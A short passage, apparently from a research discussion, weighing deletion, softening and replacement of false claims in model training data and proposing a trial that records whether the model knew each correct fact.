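The evidence therefore doesn't settle the objection, though it weakly supports deleting unfamiliar facts. No trial has compared deletion, softening and replacement on the same false claims. Such a trial would need to record beforehand whether the model knew each correct fact, then count true and false claims about new people. If the objection is right, replacement should do worst where the model didn't know the fact and best where it did.
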